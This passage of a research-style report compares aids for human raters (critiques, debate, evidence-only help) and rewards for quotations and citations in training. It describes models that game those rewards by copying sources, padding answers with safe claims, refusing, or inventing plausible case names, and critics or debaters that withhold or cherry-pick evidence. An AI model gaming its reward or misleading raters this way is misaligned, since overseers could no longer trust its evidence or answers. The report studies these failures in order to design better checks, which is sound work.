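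- **By critique:** the model criticises both answers, a person judges how serious each criticism is, and the researchers keep the answer with the less serious one. Unhelpful criticisms count as the least serious.

If the critiques contained everything the model could detect, selecting answers by critique should work as well as selecting them by detection. For summaries, detection led to better choices. The gap was about the same for small and large models, so larger models were no better at putting into words what they could detect. Detection also did better on logic puzzles, but critiques did better on addition and a reading test.

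The gap for summaries is notable because a person filtered out bad criticisms in the critique method. But the gap doesn't prove that the model detected a specific flaw and left it out of its critique. Saunders and colleagues point out that the model might recognise the style of a writer whose answers tend to be poor, and could then give a good estimate without having found anything wrong with the answer at hand.

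A false critique could be just as harmful as a missing one. Saunders and colleagues warn that a misleading critique of a good answer may look the same as a good critique of a bad answer. If developers trained a critic to produce whatever raters find convincing, they could reward it for inventing flaws, just as they can reward a policy for inventing quotations. Saunders and colleagues trained their critic only on examples, so the study doesn't show how serious this problem would be. Requiring critics to quote the source for each objection would help, as with LLM judges.

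Better critics do not necessarily produce better teams of people and models. Reviewing later work in *Human-AI Complementarity*, Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) report that CriticGPT, a 2024 critic, did better than individual people, but that people using it did no better than CriticGPT alone.

### Two models arguing

In a debate, a model that has to defend the opposite answer has more reason than a lone critic to find the passage that would show an answer is wrong. In Khan and colleagues' QuALITY debates, the judge did not see the story, which was typically about 7,000 tokens long. The judge instead read three rounds of arguments, at most 900 words in total, with verified quotations labelled.

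For comparison, other judges talked to a single adviser model, which defended the right answer half the time and the wrong one half the time. The judge did not know which it was defending. Still others had only the question and the two possible answers.

| What the judge had | Human judges | Model judges |
|---|---|---|
| The question and answers only | 60% correct | 48% correct |
| A single adviser | 78% | 54% |
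| A debate | 88% | 76% |

These are large gains, since guessing would give 50%. The human results come from 21 people and 953 verdicts, but only 47 questions. A model judge that read the whole story got 92.5% right, so debate made up much, but not all, of the accuracy the model judge lost by not reading. Khan and colleagues did not test people who had read the story. They estimate that such readers would get at least 89%, based on the original QuALITY annotators. Those annotators chose from four options per question instead of two, so the gap between debate and reading the story is probably larger than one point.

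#### What happens when the models become more persuasive

The most important result for training is that as models got better at winning approval, the judge became less accurate when a single adviser improved but more accurate when both debaters improved. Khan and colleagues made the models more persuasive by generating up to 32 versions of each argument and keeping the one that another model found most convincing.

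Using a single adviser resembles an ordinary rating task more closely than debate does, since one model presents an answer and argues for it. The fall in accuracy therefore fits Wen and colleagues' finding that raters accepted more wrong answers after training. Debate reverses the effect because both models become more persuasive, but the one with the right answer improves more, probably because real evidence is easier to find for a true answer.

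The persuasion tests mostly used model judges. When Khan and colleagues repeated the debates with people and two weaker models, accuracy was lower than with the strongest model, which fits the trend. But choosing the best of several arguments is a much weaker form of optimization than training on millions of them, and a trained debater might discover tricks that selection would never produce.

Judges who could ask the debaters questions were no more accurate than judges who only read the transcript. But combining up to six people's verdicts on the same question, weighted by their confidence, raised accuracy from 88% to between 95% and 98%.

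#### Whether an opponent can expose a cherry-picked quotation

An opposing debater can in principle expose a misleading quotation that a quotation matcher would accept. Suppose a debater claims that Okoro's ferry is covering its costs and quotes "the most in any month since 2019" from the memo. The matcher confirms that the memo contains those words. An opponent who has read the memo can reply with "Ticket income for the month did not cover fuel", which the matcher also confirms. The judge then learns the missing fact without reading the memo.

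Khan and colleagues analysed all 161 wrong verdicts by human judges, though they did not plant cherry-picked quotations to test how often these mislead judges. With a single adviser, 22% of verdicts were wrong, and evidence the adviser withheld contributed to most of those errors (about 16% of all consultations). Judges often asked for contrary evidence, but when the adviser produced none, they could not tell whether none existed or the adviser was withholding it.

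In debates, 12% of verdicts were wrong. In 67% of these, or about 8% of all debates, the debater with the right answer had chosen its quotations poorly. Often it didn't use a passage in the story that clearly proved its point or refuted its opponent. So an opponent removes much of the problem but can't be relied on to find the relevant passages in the document. In about a quarter of the wrong verdicts, the debater with the right answer also failed to respond properly to its opponent's arguments.

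Another quarter involved answers that are hard to prove with quotations. Claims about a theme or the balance of a whole document have this problem.

Debate should work better for claims that something is absent from a document. The opponent has a reason to look for a counterexample, so the rater doesn't have to search for one, though the rater must judge how good the opponent is at searching.

#### When debate is likely to help

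The debates depended heavily on verified quotations. Khan and colleagues tested a model judge with debaters who could use only quotations, only their own arguments, or both. The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Free text gives the debater defending the wrong answer more room to persuade. Without verified quotations, that debater could make up a different story, and the judge would have no way to tell.

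The models may also have been unusually easy to beat when they were wrong. Khan and colleagues found that debaters defending a wrong answer often conceded. The researchers reduced this tendency by changing the prompts and choosing the most plausible wrong answers, but any that remained would make debate look more effective than it would be with debaters that kept defending the wrong answer.

Debate also seems to help only when the judge lacks information that the debaters have. Jain and colleagues draw this conclusion from earlier experiments, and their own results are consistent with it. They showed raters two AI analyses of the same statement, one for and one against its accuracy. The raters could also search the web, and the analyses neither helped nor harmed them significantly. However, neither side could reply to the other, so neither could point out what the other had left out.

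A rater who has three minutes with a long contract falls between these two cases, because they can check some things but can't read it all. The judges in the experiments by Khan and colleagues had no access to the text, so their 88% accuracy does not show how much debate would help such a rater.

### Evidence without a verdict

A helper can also just find the evidence and leave the judgment to the rater. Jain and colleagues at Google DeepMind tested this on 1,918 sentences from answers by Gemini, Google's language model. Raters judged whether each sentence was accurate, using web searches and whatever an AI assistant showed them.

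The assistant split each sentence into separate claims, searched the web, selected verbatim quotations, explained its reasoning and gave a verdict. The researchers ran it 50 times per sentence and used the most common verdict. Its confidence was the share of valid runs that agreed with this verdict. The assistant was right on 87.7% of all sentences, compared with 75.1% for an average person working alone.

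But people did better than the assistant on sentences where its confidence was 62% or lower. There were 280 of these, about 15% of the total, and the assistant was right on only 60.5% of them. The results below are for these sentences only.

| What the assistant showed | Raters' accuracy when its verdict was right | Raters' accuracy when its verdict was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 71.3% | 61.5% |
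| Search results only | No significant change | No significant change |
| Search results and quoted evidence | 79.3% | 64.0%, no significant change |
| Verdict only | Better | No significant change |
| Verdict and confidence | Better | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning and verdict | 86% | Worse |
| Evidence, reasoning, verdict and confidence | 84% | Worse |

Quoted evidence was the only form of help that significantly raised raters' overall accuracy. A verdict with an explanation helped even more when the verdict was right, but when it was wrong, raters made more mistakes than they would have made alone. This over-reliance cancelled out the gain. It persisted even when raters were told that the assistant's confidence was low or warned that the verdict could be incorrect.

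The size of the gain from evidence is a little uncertain because the unaided figures are slightly inconsistent. If the assistant was right on 60.5% of the sentences, unaided accuracies of 71.3% on those sentences and 61.5% on the rest should average about 67%, but Jain and colleagues report 69.3%. Showing a verdict alone may also do some harm, since one of the non-significant declines came close to the significance threshold.

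#### What the result leaves out

Across all 1,918 sentences, a rater who copied the assistant's verdicts would do much better than an average rater working alone, so these results do not mean that developers should always hide verdicts. Trusting the assistant works badly mainly where it is often wrong, which is why Jain and colleagues used its confidence to decide which sentences people should check. They accepted the assistant's verdict on the high-confidence sentences and used a majority vote of raters on the rest. This combination was right on 89.3% of all sentences when raters had no help and 91.3% when they had evidence.

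Some of that two-point gain probably came from practice, because the ratings with evidence came from a later round with the same pool of people, and raters got better over time. In a final round, unaided raters were right on 82.7% of all sentences, up from 75.1%, and the combination without any assistance reached 90.3%. Evidence no longer gave these practised raters a significant advantage on the low-confidence sentences. Seeing the assistant's full output, with its verdict and confidence, made them less accurate than they were alone.

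The study also does not test what happens when the evidence itself is misleading. The researchers sorted the sentences by whether the assistant's final verdict was right, but an assistant can collect good evidence and draw the wrong conclusion from it. In those cases, raters who saw only the evidence could work out the right answer. Jain and colleagues acknowledge this limitation. The 64.0% therefore does not measure how well raters would cope with an assistant that selected real passages to support a false claim.

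The same approach would be easy to use with a long document. A program could show a rater the passages most relevant to each claim, with the surrounding text but without a conclusion of its own. But the rater would depend on the program to find the relevant passages, such as one on page 38 that corrects a number on page 3.

### How honest the helper has to be

All four aids can survive some dishonesty or error by the helper, but not the same kinds.

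| Aid | What the rater has to trust | What could go wrong unnoticed |
|---|---|---|
| Summaries of summaries | The lower summaries are accurate and complete | A false or missing fact becomes part of the source for every later rater |
| Critiques | The critic mentions the serious flaws it finds | The critic says nothing about an invented quotation |
| Debate | At least one side can expose the other's errors and tries to | Both sides overlook or avoid the same passage |
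| Evidence alone | The selection is fair | The helper leaves out the passage that contradicts the claim |

Summaries of summaries require the most trust in the helper, because raters read the helper's account instead of the source. Checking a few random passages from the source would reduce this problem, although it would catch false statements more often than omissions. Critiques require less trust if raters can check each objection against the source, but those checks won't reveal problems the critic left out.

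The main advantage of giving raters evidence alone, rather than a verdict, is that the helper does not have to reason well. But the helper can still cherry-pick the evidence.

Debate is the only one of the four methods that gives a model an incentive to look for the missing passage. It works even if one debater is trying to mislead, but not if both are. Two copies of the same model may also make the same honest mistake, such as misunderstanding a legal term. Using models from different developers might reduce that risk.

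The results suggest combining debate with showing raters only the evidence. Two models would select verified passages supporting opposite answers, and the rater would see those passages in context, without arguments or verdicts. Khan and colleagues tested a similar quotations-only condition, which gave the best accuracy of the three they compared, but their judge was a model. Testing the method with people who have only a few minutes to judge a long document would show whether it helps the raters who need it most.

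## Putting evidence checks into the training reward

Developers can also include a check on quotations, citations or support in the reward, so that the policy learns to pass it. Mistakes in the check then matter far more than they do in an audit. An audit is applied to answers the policy would have written anyway, but training makes any answer that passes more likely, including those that pass by mistake.

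Most of the policies in this section were trained with group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which samples several answers to the same question, often eight, and makes those that score above the group's average more likely. Suppose an LLM judge wrongly accepts 5% of unsupported answers, which would be a respectable error rate for an audit. If all eight answers to a hard question are unsupported, the chance that the judge accepts at least one is 1 − 0.95⁸, or 34%. If it accepts one, that answer becomes more likely, whereas if it rejects all eight, their scores are equal and the policy learns nothing. The policy therefore learns only from the judge's mistakes on such questions. If those mistakes follow a pattern, such as accepting any passage on the right topic, the policy can learn the pattern.

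### Verbatim quotations in GopherCite

DeepMind's GopherCite was an early language model trained on raters' judgments of its evidence. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues built it from Gopher, a language model with 280 billion parameters, and described it in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (2022). GopherCite reads pages found by Google Search, then writes a claim, the title of a page and one quotation from it. Constrained decoding guarantees that the quotation is verbatim.

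Raters therefore didn't need to check the wording of quotations. They judged whether each answer was plausible, meaning a reasonable reply in a conversation, and whether it was supported, meaning the quotation alone was enough to convince them that the whole answer was true. They also chose between pairs of answers, and about 33,000 of these pairs were used to train the reward model.

Menick and colleagues deliberately gave the reward model only the quotation, not the rest of the page, so that it would work from the same text as raters and users. As a result, the next sentence on the page could contradict the quotation without lowering the score.

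They used the reward model both to train the model with reinforcement learning and to pick the best of many candidate answers. The table shows how often raters found an answer both plausible and supported.

| How the system produced the answer | Factual questions | Questions asking for an explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Prompting only, with verbatim quotations | Not tested | 20.7% |
| Fine-tuning on good examples | 50.4% | 36.4% |
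| Fine-tuning, then reinforcement learning | 60.9% | 46.3% |
| Fine-tuning, best of 64 answers | 80.0% | 57.9% |
| Reinforcement learning, best of 64 or 16 answers | 74.8% | 66.9% |

Every quotation in the first row was genuine, but only about a fifth of the answers were good. Training on raters' judgments helped a lot, but each figure comes from only 115 to 121 questions and has a margin of error of six to eight points.

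GopherCite could also decline to answer, replacing its best answer with "I don't know" if that answer scored below a threshold. When it declined 30% of the questions, more than 90% of the remaining factual answers and more than 80% of the explanations were plausible and supported. It made this decision after the policy had written its answer, so the policy could not learn to earn reward by refusing.

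#### Supported answers that are not true

Menick and colleagues warn that a supporting quotation does not make an answer true. They tested GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions designed to prompt false answers. Raters found 59.3% of its answers plausible and supported, but only 22.2% truthful and informative. When asked what drinking Red Bull gives you, GopherCite answered "wings" and quoted a page about the company's slogan.

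Requiring a model to quote something contributes to this problem, because it may find nothing to quote in support of a true answer. For example, few web pages state that Red Bull does not make people grow wings.

The researchers also warn about cherry-picking. A quotation from one study can look convincing to a reader who doesn't know that several other studies failed to replicate its result. They suggest debate as a possible remedy.

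Another of GopherCite's answers shows how a model can get credit for support without explaining anything. When asked why strawberries have their seeds on the outside, it replied that they are the only fruit with seeds on the outside, and quoted almost the same words from a page. Raters marked the answer as supported but not plausible.

### Scoring each citation

In *DR Tulu*, Shao, Asai and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter deep research agent with a reward that included a separate score for citations. Each citation in the agent's reports has to name a snippet of text that its search tools returned.

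1. The program extracts the claims from the report, along with the citations for each.
2. It calculates R_fmt, the share of the different cited identifiers that match a snippet the tools returned. A report without citations gets 0.
3. An LLM judge gives each claim c a recall score, r(c), of 1 if the cited snippets fully support it, 0.5 if they partly do, and 0 if they don't. A claim without a citation gets 1 if the judge thinks it needs none, and 0 otherwise.
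4. The judge also gives each claim a precision score, p(c), of 1 if the snippets are relevant and 0 if they aren't. A claim without a citation gets 1.
5. The program combines the two scores for each claim, averages the results over all claims, and adds the share of citations that match:

$$f(c) = \frac{2\,r(c)\,p(c)}{r(c)+p(c)}, \qquad r_{\text{cit}} = 0.6\,\overline{F_1} + 0.4\,R_{\text{fmt}}$$

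Here $\overline{F_1}$ is the average of f(c), and f(c) is 0 if both of its parts are 0. A claim with relevant but only partial support gets 0.67.

Suppose someone asks whether Okoro's ferry covered its costs in March, and each sentence of the memo is a snippet. An honest answer makes two claims: ticket income did not cover fuel, and the free tickets probably explain part of the shortfall. The memo fully supports the first claim. The second is a sensible inference, but it isn't stated in the memo, so the judge calls it partly supported.

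A padded answer makes six safe claims, each with a correct citation:

- The ferry carried 4,100 passengers in March.
- That was the most in any month since 2019.
- Tickets were free in the first week.
- Most passengers travelled that week.
- Captain Reyes would not run the boat in winter.
- The council votes in June.

It then concludes that the ferry paid its way, citing the sentence about passenger numbers. This is false, so the claim gets 0.

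| Answer | Average claim score | Citations that match | Citation reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Honest answer | 0.83 | 100% | 0.90 |
| Padded answer with a false conclusion | 0.86 | 100% | 0.91 |
| "The memo does not settle this", without a citation | 1.00 | None | 0.60 |
| The false conclusion alone | 0 | 100% | 0.40 |

The padded answer gets the higher reward even though it is wrong about the only thing the user asked. Four of its safe claims come from splitting two of the memo's sentences in half, so a program that extracted larger claims would give it less credit. Removing the inference from the honest answer would raise its reward to 1.00, although the inference is arguably its most helpful part.

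The answer in the third row gets only 0.60, even assuming that the memo really doesn't settle the question and that the judge thinks saying so needs no citation. An answer whose citations all match can get the same score with only one in three of its claims supported.

These figures cover only the citation score. DR Tulu's main reward came from rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge applies to each report. Under a good rubric, the padded answer should lose marks for its false conclusion. During training, a language model compares the policy's latest reports and adds new criteria, including some that penalise unwanted behaviour. Shao and colleagues give the example of copying text word for word to raise citation precision. In a small test with a single question, the new criteria made irrelevant Python code less common in the answers.

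However, the system deletes any added criterion on which all the reports score the same. If every report copied its sources equally, the system could delete a criterion against copying when it was most needed.

On a benchmark of scientific questions, reinforcement learning raised citation precision by 25.2 percentage points and recall by 20.0. The citation score probably contributed little to these gains. It was used for only the first 650 training steps, and when the researchers continued one run both with and without it, performance was about the same.

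### Earning credit by copying

A simpler reward is the share of an answer's sentences that the source supports, often called faithfulness. *Copying Is Not Grounding* (Pham, Vu and colleagues, 2026) shows that a model can raise this share by copying from the source. Copied sentences are almost always supported, while sentences the model writes itself may contain mistakes.

Let s_c be the share of copied sentences that the source supports, s_a the same share for sentences the model wrote itself, and ρ the share of sentences that are copied. The reward is then

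$$R = s_a + \rho\,(s_c - s_a)$$

In one dataset with human labels, 1.9% of copied sentences and 12.2% of other sentences were unsupported. At those rates, a model that increased its copying from 20% to 80% of its sentences would raise its reward from about 0.90 to 0.96 without making its own sentences any more reliable.

Pham and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, on this reward. They also tried two common defences: a KL penalty, which reduces the reward as the policy drifts from the original model, and a copy penalty, which reduces it for copied text. In the table, an empty sentence is one that the question alone would support, such as "The song was released" in answer to a question about a song.

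| Training | Faithfulness reward | Copied text | Average length | Empty sentences | Refusals | Match with reference answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 87.1% | 38.8% | 74 words | 21.5% | 6.1% | 45.5% |
| Faithfulness reward | 98.9% | 72.8% | 14 words | 18.1% | 0% | 27.6% |
| With a KL penalty | 92.3% | 39.2% | 60 words | 28.5% | 14.7% | 41.8% |
| With a copy penalty | 92.0% | 11.8% | 37 words | 67.4% | 64.5% | 20.2% |

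The faithfulness reward rose in every version, but the answers got worse. Without a penalty, the model mostly copied short passages. The KL penalty prevented the increase in copying, but the model refused more than twice as often. With the copy penalty, it refused to answer almost two thirds of the questions, since a refusal contains very little for the checker to reject.

#### Credit for sentences the model wrote

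GRPO adds to the problem because it reinforces or discourages every sentence in an answer equally. Among the sentences it reinforced or discouraged in sampled answers, it reinforced 75.5% of those the model had written itself with real support, 72.0% of the copied sentences and 58.8% of the empty ones.

Pham and colleagues propose scoring each sentence separately and giving credit only if it passes three tests.

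- The model did not copy it. A sentence counts as copied if at least half its words are in exact matches of five or more words with the source.
- It is not empty, so the checker would not accept it from the question alone.
- The source supports it. The credit increases with p, the checker's probability that it does.

With the threshold of 0.5 that they used, a sentence that passes the first two tests earns

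$$\max\{0,\; 1+\log_2 p\}$$

This scoring gives no credit at a probability of 0.5, 0.85 at 0.9, and full credit at 1. Training then compares each sentence with all the sentences in the eight sampled answers to that question, so a copied sentence can't gain credit from good sentences around it.

Tests of this method covered four models and five datasets. An independent LLM judge found that the unsupported share of the models' own sentences fell by a median of 38%. The number of supported sentences they wrote rose by 46%, and they copied less and refused less in every case. People who checked one model's answers found that 24.8% of sentences were unsupported, compared with 33.2% before training. When training scored sentences separately but left out the tests for copying and emptiness, the models copied more than the originals in every case.

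The method has two drawbacks for raters. First, it encourages the model to answer even when the source doesn't contain the answer. Qwen3.5-9B's refusal rate fell from 4.9% to 0.2% on average, and the judge preferred the original model's refusals when the passages did not answer the question. Second, it gives no credit for verbatim quotations, which are the easiest evidence for a rater to look up. Developers could avoid this second problem by having the model put its quotations in a separate field, as GopherCite does, and applying the copying test only to the claims.

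A close paraphrase also passes the copying test, because the test only checks for matching words. The trained models don't seem to have exploited this weakness much, since they wrote fewer near-copies than the original models in 17 of the 20 combinations of model and dataset. Larger models, or models trained for longer, might exploit it more.

### Citations that only look right

In *Better Call Reward*, Sahoo and Shenk (2026) deliberately used a bad reward to see what a legal model would learn from it. They trained Qwen3-8B on yes-or-no legal questions and rewarded it for the number of citations, the number of legal terms and the length of the answer, but not for being correct.

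The average number of citation patterns per answer rose from 0.056 to 0.609, and legal terms rose from 0.094 to 1.075. To see whether the citations looked plausible, the researchers extracted 12 case names from the trained model's answers to a separate set of 84 questions. All 12 passed a structural check that was not part of the reward. The check requires only that each party's name have at least three characters, so "Okoro v. Reyes" would pass whether or not the case exists.

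Some of the names look like distorted versions of real ones, such as "Bowers v. Hardy", which resembles the 1986 Supreme Court case *Bowers v. Hardwick*. "Boxx v. Long" appeared five times. Sahoo and Shenk caution against calling any of the names hallucinations before checking the full answer and a case database. Their program kept only one word per party, so "States v. Scott" is a shortened *United States v. Scott*, and "Shoe v. Washington" is probably a correct reference to *International Shoe v. Washington*.

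The share of responses that included the required "Answer: Yes" or "Answer: No" also fell, from 90.0% before training to 10.9% afterwards. The model may have reached the 256-token limit before answering, rather than learned to avoid the question. It had to put its answer last, and the reward for length continued to rise beyond the limit.

Sahoo and Shenk suggest counting only citations that appear in a case database. That would remove the reward for inventing cases, but a model could still be rewarded for listing famous cases unrelated to the question.

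### Evidence that is enough to answer the question

*REFACT* (Jin, Dai and colleagues, 2026) describes a reward for citations that would let someone else find the answer. The models mark the facts they take from a long document as they reason about a question. The reward depends on the format, the final answer and two tests of the evidence.

- **Traceability:** everything the model cites must be among the supporting facts that the dataset's annotators marked.
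- **Answerability:** another model, GPT-4o, must be able to find the correct answer from the cited text alone.

The cherry-picked ferry quotation, "the most in any month since 2019", would fail the answerability test because it gives no information about ticket income or fuel.

The table shows average scores for how closely the final answers matched the reference answers, out of 100, on five sets of questions.

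| Reward | 4-billion-parameter model | 8-billion-parameter model |
|---|---|---|
| Format and correct answer | 54.8 | 57.5 |
| The same, plus traceability | 54.4 | 56.5 |
| The same, plus traceability and answerability | 55.3 | 58.4 |

Traceability alone slightly lowered the average, but adding answerability to it gave the best result for both models. The differences are small, and the researchers did not test answerability without traceability. The full training, which began with imitation of a stronger model's reasoning, also made the evidence more concise. The larger model restated 7 facts per question, down from 22 before training, and those facts matched the annotated ones better.

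Answerability is a good defence against cherry-picking here because Jin and colleagues already know the right answer. Quotations chosen to support a wrong answer should not lead GPT-4o to the right one. For an ordinary question about a contract, nobody knows the right answer in advance. A developer could still test whether the quotations lead to the policy's own answer, but cherry-picked quotations would pass that test.

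GPT-4o might also find the right answer without enough evidence. One question asks which body of water is near the birthplace of the footballer George Mills. If a model cited only the words "River Thames", GPT-4o would probably guess correctly even though nothing in the citation connects the river to Mills. GPT-4o may also remember some answers from its training, and running the same test with no citations would show how often this happens.

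### The shortcut each reward leaves open

Each of these checks prevents one kind of bad evidence and leaves a cheaper way to earn the reward than careful reading.

| What earns the reward | What it discourages | What can still earn it |
|---|---|---|
| Correct form | Badly formatted citations | Invented sources with plausible names |
| Existence | Invented sources and quotations | Real sources that are irrelevant |
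| Support | Claims that go beyond their citations | Copying, padding and cherry-picking |
| Support for the model's own sentences | Copying and empty sentences | Close paraphrase and cherry-picking |
| Evidence that leads to a known correct answer | Cherry-picking for a wrong answer | Quoting only the answer |

Combining checks helps when they cover different weaknesses. Adding an existence check to a support check doesn't catch copying, because copied text passes both.

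#### Random audits

Developers could have a person read the whole document for a random sample of training answers and run quicker checks on the rest. As the earlier spot-check calculation showed, a small sample can miss a single false quotation on which the whole argument depends. It is more likely to catch habits that affect most answers, such as copying or padding, because almost any sample will include them.

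Developers should also keep some checks out of the reward. Pham and colleagues used a judge from a different model family that was not used in training, which makes their results more convincing. Sahoo and Shenk based a warning score on the same three features as their reward. After training, nearly every answer scored close to the maximum, though most were wrong, so the score could no longer separate good answers from bad ones.

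#### Credit for abstaining

A fixed reward for answering "the document does not say" can encourage either invention or needless refusals, as earlier examples showed, because the right reward depends on whether the document contains the answer. GopherCite's threshold avoids training the policy to refuse, but its reward model receives only the quotation from the page, so it can give a weak answer a low score but can't check whether the page contains a better one.

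A developer could use each training question twice, once with the relevant passage in the document and once with it removed. A refusal to answer would earn credit only when the passage had been removed. The developer would have to make sure that no other passage answers the question, which is easier when the answer is a date than when it is a theme.

#### A judge that sees the full source

A judge with the whole document can notice when an answer omits a passage that contradicts it, but only if it is instructed to check for omissions. The checker that Pham and colleagues used had all the passages the model had, but it checked only whether they supported each sentence. "March was the ferry's busiest month since 2019" would pass that check even with the full memo available. The judge also needs to answer the user's question from the memo and compare that answer with the policy's.

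This costs more, and judges make mistakes with long texts too. A judge that misses page 38 of a report will reward answers that ignore it, and the policy may learn to neglect evidence from later pages. Developers can test for this before training by planting a contradiction at different points in a document and measuring how often the judge finds it.
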